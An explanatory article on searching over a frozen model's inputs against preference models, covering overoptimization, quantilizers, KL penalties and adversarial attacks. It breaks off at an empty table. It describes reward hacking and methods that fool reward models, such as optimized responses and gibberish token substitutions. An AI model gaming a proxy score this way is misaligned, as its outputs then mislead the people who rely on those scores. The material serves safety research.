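# Optimizing a model's conditioning input instead of its weights, and the exploits this finds

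## Frozen models, conditioning inputs and preference models

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or actions after training on many examples of them. Developers who want its outputs to score higher on some measure can change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or they can leave the weights alone and search for a better input, such as a reworded prompt. Searching over inputs often takes fewer resources, since one copy of the model can then serve many purposes, and it seems milder because the model itself stays the same. Both methods can still lead to reward hacking, where the score goes up while the quality it stands for stays flat or gets worse.

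### Conditioning inputs

A conditional generative model turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs. For a language model, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write this distribution as $\pi(y \mid x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. The model builds $y$ one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole output is a product:

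$$\pi(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j};\theta)$$

The prompt appears in every factor, so a change to it can shift the probability of every token in the output. A frozen model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the search. A conditioning input is whatever a user or developer supplies to select the frozen model's behaviour, and a search can adjust at least seven kinds.

| Conditioning input | What it is | Example |
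|---|---|---|
| Token prompt | Ordinary text that accompanies the task | "Answer in two sentences", placed before a question |
| Soft prompt | A sequence of continuous vectors in the place of word embeddings | Five tuned vectors before a film review, which make a general model output "positive" or "negative" |
| Return target | The total reward that an agent should achieve | "500 points", supplied to a game-playing agent along with the screen |
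| Guidance signal | A term added at each sampling step of a diffusion model | A push, at every step, towards images that a classifier labels "cat" |
| Noise vector | The random numbers from which a diffusion model makes an image | A second draw of noise, which yields a different dog for the same prompt |
| Latent goal | A point in a learned representation space that an agent should reach | The encoding of a photograph of a closed drawer, supplied to a robot arm |
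| Steering vector | A fixed vector added to a model's internal activations | A "formal tone" direction, which makes a chat model write stiffly |

A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and a text prompt can only use the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction by placing a soft prompt, a block of free vectors $P_e$, in front of the embedded text $X_e$. They fed the combined matrix $[P_e; X_e]$ through the frozen model and adjusted only $P_e$, using gradient descent, which repeatedly changes numbers slightly in the direction that improves an objective. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. The tuned vectors don't have to lie near the embedding of any real word.

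Return targets differ from the other inputs because the model has to learn what they mean. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for language models. Developers score a set of existing outputs, add each score as an extra token to the prompt that produced the output, and train the model to reproduce the output given both. After training, a user includes the highest score in the prompt. The model therefore has experience only of the targets that appear in its training data.

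A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats this process as a fixed mapping in which the noise determines the image once the weights and prompt are held constant. This makes it possible to search over the noise, but noise is a conditioning input only in a broad sense, because a random number generator normally supplies it and it carries no request. Steering vectors also qualify only broadly, since they enter in the middle of the network, where the model received no outside input during training. Both belong on the list because they select behaviour while the weights stay fixed, and because a search can push them to values that ordinary use never produces.

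### Preference models

A search needs a score, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned one from comparisons. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour, asked which clip was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. Such a network is a preference model, or reward model. The usual link between its scores and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the network assigns score $r(A)$ to output $A$ and $r(B)$ to output $B$, then

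$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give each output a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to give the choices people made a higher probability. Each comparison raises the preferred output's score and lowers the rejected output's score, and the effect is strongest where the network had the order wrong.

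The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 has meaning only in relation to the outputs that people compared. For an output unlike any of those, the score is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the network may learn that longer is better without limit, and the data contains nothing to correct it at lengths where this is no longer true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the problem as a shift in distribution, because harder optimization produces outputs that differ more from those that people labelled.

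Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem early. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Much larger preference models have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find responses that a target preference model scored highly but a second preference model scored low. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three then-leading preference models, the largest of which had 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and some had random text in the middle. The result shows that such responses exist and that an optimizer can find them, but it gives little evidence of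 how often they occur by accident, because the attacker was searching for them.

### Searching over weights, inputs and samples

Cai and colleagues set out both ways of raising a score as optimization problems. Let $r(x,y)$ be the proxy score of output $y$ on task $x$, and let $\pi_0$ be the original model. A search over weights looks for a new model $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

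A search over inputs keeps $\pi_0$ and looks for a conditioning input $c$:

$$\max_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks and sampled outputs. The same two problems arise for image generators, where $c$ can be a noise vector.

The formulas differ in what is varied and in one term. The weight search subtracts a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. Cai and colleagues include this penalty partly to prevent reward hacking. Their input search has no penalty, though one could add it. Leaving it out is harmless only if frozen weights already keep the outputs close to ordinary ones, which is an empirical question.

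The penalty uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution over outputs has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose a model gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and a new prompt makes the two equally likely. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx -0.29+0.80=0.51$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the prompt instead makes 99% of answers long, the divergence is about 2.2 nats. The divergence is zero if the distribution doesn't change, and infinite if the new distribution includes an output to which the old one gave zero probability.

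KL divergence as defined here compares outputs and does not measure how strange an input looks. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition to the prompt may change it very little. Limiting the number of edited words is therefore a poor substitute for limiting divergence.

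Best-of-n falls between searching over weights and searching over inputs. It samples $n$ outputs from a fixed model with a fixed input and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This selection changes the distribution of outputs the user receives, and the divergence from the model's original distribution grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. Best-of-n can only return outputs the model already produces, but it can make rare ones common. If an output that the proxy overrates appears once in 1,000 draws on average, a pool of 10 samples contains it about 1% of the time and a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time.

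### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization against a preference model continues. Having people grade every output would have cost too much, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the proxies, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

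For best-of-n, a simple formula fits the gold score:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

$\alpha$ is the rate at which true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty strength above) is the rate at which the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores.

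The curve may not hold for input search, for two reasons. First, the gold model is a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment leaves out any gap between its labels and what people really want. Second, the searches covered only weights and samples. Gao and colleagues list Decision Transformers, agents that act on a return target, among the forms of optimization they had not explored.

A newer result concerns how much true gain is available before the fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive it from a simplified model of the problem. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

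$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Adding comparisons raises the ceiling slowly. By this formula, a 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by about 40%.

The experiments covered that same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With error-free labels, the predicted dependence on $M$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm (0.990 against 0.992). Tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root, but the evidence for slow growth is still stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

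### Scorer failure and generator failure

A bad output can get a high score in two ways, and arguments about input search often depend on which one is involved.

In a scorer failure, the generator does nothing unusual. Suppose the preference model overrates length, and the generator is the model that gives long answers 10% of the time. An everyday prompt asking for thorough answers could raise that to 50%, a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, and the score would rise with no gain in quality. Wahi notes that a scorer's errors can lie close to the model's ordinary behaviour, where a small change is enough to concentrate probability on them. Conversely, a large change is harmless if it goes in a direction where the scorer is accurate. Best-of-n isolates this failure because it never gives the generator an unfamiliar input. The generator therefore did not have to malfunction to produce the peak and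 fall that Gao and colleagues found with best-of-n.

In a generator failure, the search finds an input that drives the model outside what it learned. That input might be a soft prompt far from every word embedding, or a return target twice as high as any in the data. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs can be broken or meaningless. Tang and colleagues found that optimizing noise vectors sometimes produced high-scoring images outside the distribution the model had learned. For language models, being outside the distribution is a matter of degree because, as Wahi notes, a standard language model gives every finite sequence of tokens some positive probability. The practical test is whether ordinary sampling would ever produce the output.

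The failures often occur together, because the preference model has no comparisons for broken outputs, but they need different remedies. More comparisons of ordinary outputs would correct the overrating of length, but would do little about a soft prompt that produces gibberish nobody labeled. Restricting the search to natural text would rule out that soft prompt without correcting the overrating of length.

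Strange outputs that fool one preference model may also be easier to detect than ordinary-looking ones, because disagreement with a second model can reveal them. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two preference models, trained on the same data in a different order, correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.70 on outputs from their attack. On ordinary outputs it was −0.05, so disagreement gave almost no information about quality.

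When does searching over a frozen model's inputs find some that are unlike anything in its training data and produce outputs that score well with a preference model but aren't good?

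## The view that conditioning keeps a model close to its training data

Some researchers expect such inputs to be rare as long as developers ask a model for something it has already seen. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argues this in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, starting with two ways to get a picture of a cat. One is to adjust an image's pixels to maximize a classifier's "cat" score, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that looks like no real cat. The other is to ask a generative model for an image that would have the caption "cat", which produces a picture of an ordinary cat.

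The pixel search goes wherever the classifier's extrapolated scores are highest, whereas the caption only narrows down which training images the generative model's output should resemble. If conditioning inputs generally work this way, asking for a better output should give one of the better outputs people already produce, rather than a strange one that fools the scorer.

### Three ways to condition on reward

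Marks applies the idea to agents that learn from records of people doing a task, such as playing the video game Breakout, and then act on a target score. Given a high target, such an agent imitates a person who scored that much. The records also show behavior that the score doesn't measure. If nobody in the data knocks over a vase, the agent is unlikely to do so, even if there is no penalty for it in the score and it would save time.

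The price is that the agent can do little better than the best people in its data. Marks would raise that ceiling with online training, in which the agent acts, its own attempts join the data, and it trains on the mixture. How safe this is depends on what "high reward" means, and he considers three versions:

- **A fixed target.** The developer picks a satisfactory reward, say 100 points, and always asks for that. A score of 10,000 doesn't match the request, so the agent has no reason to pursue it.
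- **A percentile.** The developer asks for a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far. The target rises as the agent improves, but it always refers to something the agent has done fairly often. Marks favours this version.
- **Exponential weighting.** The agent favours every output in proportion to $\exp(\text{reward})$, so each extra point multiplies an output's weight by about 2.7. Marks is more nervous about this version, because a high enough reward can outweigh any degree of strangeness.

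Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the agent's ordinary behaviour and scores 20 points more than anything else. Exponential weighting multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which gives it a probability of 99.8%. Asking for a score in the top 5% raises its probability at most 20-fold, to one in 50,000.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) nevertheless uses exponential weighting, with an agent trained on a mixture of expert and non-expert play. At each step the agent predicts how likely each possible return is, and the method multiplies those probabilities by $\exp(\kappa R)$, where $R$ is the return and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the weighting. It then samples a target return from the reweighted distribution. With a moderate $\kappa$, the target is high but still plausible under the agent's predictions.

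### Exponential weighting and KL-penalized training

Exponential weighting has an exact counterpart among methods that change a model's weights. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that it gives the best possible solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The proof takes a few lines. For a single task, and with the KL divergence written out, the penalized objective of the weight search is

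$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the original probability times the exponential weight. These products don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, $Z$, to get a proper distribution:

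$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best model is $\pi^*$. With $\beta=1$, this is exactly exponential weighting as Marks describes it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's states.

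Suppose a model gives long answers 10% of the time, and a preference model scores them 2 points above short ones. With a penalty of $\beta=1$, the relative weights are $0.9$ for short answers and $0.1\times e^2\approx 0.74$ for long ones, so the share of long answers rises to 45%. With $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 86%, and with $\beta=2$ it rises to only 23%.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief about which outputs to produce. Without the penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty preserves the variety and fluency of the original model.

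An agent that takes return targets can sample from $\pi^*$ without any change to its weights. It draws a return $R$ with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R}$, where $P(R)$ is how often that return occurs in the data, and acts on that target. Conditioning and weight training can therefore produce the same distribution of outputs, which weakens any claim that conditioning is safer in itself. Marks expects this exponential weighting to overfit a preference model about as much as KL-penalized training does.

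The penalty also doesn't guarantee that true quality improves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that explicit KL penalties raise the proxy score reached at a given KL distance but not the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can respond as selection for a proxy gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to its high scores, which the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't specify.

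### Quantilizers

The percentile version has a stronger guarantee. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for agents in general under the name "quantilizer" (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

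Any action in that top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. With $q=0.01$, no action can become more than 100 times as likely. If one in a million of the base distribution's actions is a disaster, the quantilizer causes that disaster at most once in 10,000 tries, however highly the proxy rates it. The same limit applies to average harm. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative,

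$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(y)]$$

The developer doesn't have to know what the cost is or which actions cause it. Taylor also proved that no rule can do better in the worst case. If a rule makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely, all the hidden cost might come from that action. Among the rules that stay within that limit, picking from the top fraction gains the most utility.

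The guarantee is an instance of a general fact about conditioning. If an event $C$ has probability $p$ under the base distribution, then by Bayes' rule

$$\pi_0(y\mid C)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,P(C\mid y)}{p}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_0(y)}{p}$$

For a quantilizer, $C$ is the event that the score lies in the top fraction $q$, so $p=q$. Conditioning on an event that happens half the time can at most double the probability of any output, while conditioning on a one-in-a-billion event can multiply it by a billion.

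The guarantee is only relative to the base distribution, so if 1% of ordinary actions are harmful and score well, the top 1% could all be harmful. It also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. An agent that picks from the top 1% at each of three steps can make a particular sequence $100^3$, or a million, times as likely, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million sequence common. A developer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but then the agent must commit to a plan before it sees how events unfold.

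In *Take 13*, Charlie Steiner applies the same reasoning to language models. He argues for conditioning them on human ratings and asking for a rating that is high "but still regularly gotten by humans". Reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes towards the highest rating available, even if that means exploiting the raters' biases. Steiner concedes that conditioning also exploits the raters somewhat, and more so as the requested rating becomes more extreme.

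### How much capability the limit allows

Adam Jermyn doubts that quantilizers offer much. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* he imagines training a language model on human writing, prompting it to describe how a good person would accomplish some task, and keeping only the best of many samples. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a person. Taking more samples yields better plans, but only by selecting outputs that a person would be unlikely to write, and he thinks this is also what adds the danger. The model might write as a biologist on the best day of her life, or as a deceptive AI that pretends to be a biologist.

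The method also takes a lot of computing power. Picking from the top 1% takes roughly 100 samples and gives about 6.6 bits of selection, where each bit halves the options. Twenty bits would take about a million samples and would loosen the limit on harm to a factor of a million. Jermyn suspects that the same computing power would be better used to train a larger model for longer.

In the comments on his post, one reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score, and that nobody expects them to be safer than the generative model they start from. Marks replied that the extra sampling becomes unnecessary if the training data include rewards, because the developer can then ask directly for the top 5%. He also suggested asking only for fairly good research and letting online training slowly raise that standard. Jermyn did not find this very comforting,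 since a gradual path could still lead from an ordinary person to a dangerous system.

Marks and a commenter disagreed about whether the path would be gradual. Marks gave the example of an agent that remembers 10,000 attempts and stumbles on one exploit with an enormous reward. The top 5% then contains 500 attempts, 499 of them honest. A model that switched to the exploit would predict those 499 badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more common, and people would have time to notice it. The commenter objected that one extreme reward could change the agent's whole estimate of which rewards are possible, and so change its behaviour. Marks answered that the method takes its percentile from the stored attempts, not from the agent's estimate. That is a good reply for this design, but it depends on the model learning in proportion to the data, which neither of them tested.

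Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, addresses how to choose $q$. He proposes tying it to how reliable the proxy is. Suppose tests on ordinary outputs show that the proxy's average error is at most $k$. Error is a cost like any other, so among a quantilizer's choices the average error is at most $k/q$. This gives a guaranteed level of true quality:

$$\text{true quality}\;\ge\;\text{average proxy score of the top fraction }q\;-\;\frac{k}{q}$$

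Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction $q$ then has an average score of $1-q/2$. With $k=0.02$, the guarantee is highest at $q=0.2$, where it is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for unselected outputs. Picking from the top 2% raises the average proxy score to 0.99 but lowers the guarantee to slightly below zero. If the proxy were 100 times as accurate, the guarantee would be highest when picking from the top 2%, where it would be 0.98.

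Taylor had already derived a rule of this kind for average error. Gillen extends it to a proxy that also estimates its own uncertainty. The best rule then sometimes excludes the highest scores because the estimates there are too noisy. His approach needs a trustworthy limit on the proxy's error, but theoretical limits can be loose. One he cites puts an image classifier's error rate at no more than about 16%, when the actual rate is about 1.8%. He also acknowledges that capping optimization reduces capability, which would tempt developers to bypass the cap.

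### What success conditioning optimizes

Many systems condition on success without anyone choosing a quantile. Developers collect attempts, keep those that succeeded, and train a model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this procedure solves a specific optimization problem. It makes the largest improvement possible, to a first approximation, while staying within a certain distance of the original behaviour. The distance is the chi-squared divergence:

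$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-1\right)^2$$

The data determine the allowed distance, so nobody sets it. In any situation, three quantities are exactly equal: the relative gain in success from changing the next action, the chi-squared distance the behaviour moves, and how much the original behaviour's success rate varies between actions (its variance divided by the square of its mean). The behaviour therefore changes little when the choice of action has little effect on success.

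Russo's example has two slot machines, one that pays out 49.5% of the time and one that pays out 50.5%. An agent that plays them equally often wins 50% of the time, and 50.5% of its wins come from the better machine. Conditioned on winning, the agent therefore plays the better machine 50.5% of the time and wins 50.005% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. It typically fails by leaving the policy almost unchanged.

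The chi-squared distance also restricts rare actions much more tightly than KL divergence does. If an action's original probability is one in a million, a KL limit of 1 nat allows it to rise to about 9.5%, whereas a chi-squared limit of 1 allows only about 0.1%. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties meant to prevent reward hacking in five environments and found that chi-squared often preserved more true reward than KL.

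These guarantees hold only if "success" means what the developer wants. Russo gives an example in which it means exceeding a high score. Each of 99 machines pays 0.5 on average, but usually close to 0 or 1, and one other machine reliably pays about 0.9. Conditioning on a payout above 0.9 favours the reliable machine, which exceeds that level 58% of the time, compared with about 20% for a typical volatile one. Conditioning on a payout above 0.99 favours the volatile machines, which typically exceed that level about 6% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the reliable one. The agent then learns to prefer machines that are worse on average, even though every payout it conditioned on really occurred. Later experiments examine this kind of failure in return-conditioned agents.

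### When a search chooses the condition

These results all concern a condition that someone fixes in advance and that the model has learned. An optimizer that tries thousands of prompts or adjusts a soft prompt chooses the condition itself, which undermines the guarantee in two ways.

The $1/p$ limit is weak when the condition is rare. If a prompt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the training data, the limit is a factor of a trillion, which excludes almost nothing. A soft prompt far from every word embedding doesn't correspond to any event in the data, so $p$ is undefined.

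The model may also not have learned the right response to the condition. The formula describes exact conditioning, and Russo leaves the effects of limited data and imperfect models largely open. Training corrects a model's responses to the inputs in its data, but a search can settle on an input where the model's response is wrong in a way that raises its score. This is why other researchers regard input search as a form of adversarial attack. Even if every candidate prompt is ordinary, picking the one with the highest proxy score also selects for the scorer's errors, just as best-of-n does with outputs.

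The base distribution has a related problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can only keep an agent close to a model of trusted people, not to the people themselves. Suppose people would never take some action, but the model gives it a one-in-1,000 chance because nothing in the data rules it out. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can then take that action one time in ten without violating its limit. Measuring KL divergence from the model doesn't reveal the problem either, since an agent can match the model exactly and still have infinite KL divergence from the people the model imitates.

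Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger version for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One such explanation is that people act normally until some new event happens and then pursue maximum reward. Data from before the event is no evidence against this explanation. So after any new event that is simple to describe, an agent can pursue nearly maximal reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. They also trained a language model with a KL penalty and found behaviour that fits parts of the argument. They called the result bad but not catastrophic, and said current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

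The objection about search is weaker against Marks's proposal than against his general argument. A percentile of past rewards is a condition with a known frequency, and a developer who always asks for the top 5% isn't searching. The objection still applies when someone optimizes a prompt, a soft prompt or a latent goal against a preference model.

Marks lists novel inputs as one weakness of his argument, because a model may respond to them with novel outputs. When a commenter warned that an agent might behave wildly once it came closer to a vase than people ever do, he agreed that this was still a problem. He also notes that the image generator DALL-E 2 produced normal-looking pictures from gibberish, and that the language model GPT-3 continued nonsense questions in an ordinary way. He calls this weak evidence that models stay predictable on strange inputs. It is even weaker evidence for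 input search, because a few examples show how a model usually responds, while an optimizer tries thousands of inputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, however unusual the response.

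## The view that searching over inputs is an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a model fail, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels that a classifier mislabels. Optimizing a prompt or a latent vector against a preference model has the same structure, even when nobody intends an attack. The optimizer tries candidates and keeps those with higher scores, whether the outputs are good or the preference model has scored them wrongly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) makes this comparison for reinforcement learning from human feedback, treating the language model being trained as an adversary of the preference model.

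The argument has four steps:

1. Training examples cover a small part of the inputs that a model can accept.
2. Nothing in the score keeps a search inside that part.
3. Outside it, both the generator and the scorer make large errors, and the highest scores tend to lie where both kinds of error raise the score.
4. A stronger search compares more candidates, so it selects more error.

The evidence for the first step is clearest for images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that each consist of 3,072 numbers. They estimated how many independent directions a group of images varies in, using the participation ratio:

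$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If the variance is equal along $k$ directions and zero along the rest, $d=k$. Photographs of one class, such as cats, had a $d$ of about 10. The researchers also started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed a cat. The resulting images looked like static to people and had a $d$ of about 3,060.

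Some of that spread comes from the starting noise, which varies in every direction. But the search had to move only a short distance to reach high confidence, so the region that the classifier labels "cat" must pass close to almost any random image. Across 18 networks, those that were harder to fool had regions spanning fewer directions, but even the most robust averaged about 250. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, had a region just as large for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The study covers only images, with language left to future work.

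### How selection concentrates error

Suppose a search compares $n$ outputs of equal true quality, and the scorer adds an independent error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The winner is then the output with the largest error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for its expected size:

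$$m_n \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n)+0.942\big)^4$$

If true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation as the error, the winner's proxy score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, half from quality and half from error.

| Candidates compared | Largest error, if quality is equal | Winner's proxy score, if quality varies | Winner's true quality, if quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
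| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

True quality keeps rising in the last column, so selecting for errors doesn't by itself make outputs worse. It makes the score overestimate quality by a growing amount. Quality can fall only if the errors are larger in some places than in others, which is why the argument needs its third step.

For example, suppose 1% of the candidates are strange. Their true quality is always −5, but the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 4. Among 1,000 candidates, an ordinary one still wins about nine times in ten, with a true quality of about 2.3. A million candidates include about 10,000 strange ones, and the best of those scores 10.4 on average, compared with 6.9 for the best ordinary one. A strange candidate now wins almost every time, so the winner's true quality drops to −5. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with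 best-of-n, where true quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

The calculation simplifies real searches in two ways. Similar outputs share errors, so 1,000 near-copies of one answer offer far less choice than 1,000 independent draws. The calculation also assumes random sampling, where the largest error grows slowly (going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 1.6). An optimizer that follows the slope of the score can reach points that random sampling would almost never find.

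### Fooling images and generators as priors

Researchers saw this effect in image classifiers long before preference models became common. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by making random changes and keeping the versions that a classifier assigned to some class with the most confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, this search produced images that a handwritten-digit classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence but that people couldn't recognize as digits. Against a classifier of photographs with 1,000 classes, images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88%. Images built pixel by pixel reached only 22%, even with four times as many generations, so the attack's success depended on how the search built images as well as how long it ran.

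The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures. Their leading explanation was that a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be much larger than the part that real photographs occupy. They suggested that a generative model might help because it could assign a low probability to fooling images. However, the generative models of the time couldn't handle such complex images.

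Two years later, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, put a frozen image generator $G$ in front of a frozen classifier. They searched only over the generator's input code $z$, to raise the activation $\Phi$ of one of the classifier's units:

$$\max_z\;\Phi(G(z))-\lambda\lVert z\rVert$$

The resulting images looked almost real, partly because the search was constrained. The small penalty $\lambda$ kept the code from growing too large, and the researchers also kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs. Limiting the range substantially improved the images, which suggests that without this limit the search was reaching codes that the generator hadn't learned to handle.

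Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wrote the general method as an update with separate terms:

$$\text{change in } x \;=\; a\,\nabla\log p(x)\;+\;b\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;\text{noise}$$

Here $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each term. The first term moves the image $x$ towards realistic images, and the second moves it towards the requested class $y$. With $a=0$ the method can produce fooling images. Guidance in diffusion models combines similar terms, and their balance matters there too. When someone optimizes the input to a frozen generator, the generator itself has to keep the image realistic, and it can do so only for inputs where its training still applies.

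### Errors in preference models

Preference models for text also give high scores to meaningless inputs. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026) attacked two of them, including one that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the preference model's score, but applied a fixed substitution that replaced its tokens with others before scoring. The preference model therefore received a jumble of word fragments, computer code and several languages. They tried two substitutions, sampled eight responses to each of 100 prompts, and compared their scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

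| Text | Top-ranked model: mean score | Top-ranked model: beat GPT-5 | Second model: mean score | Second model: beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
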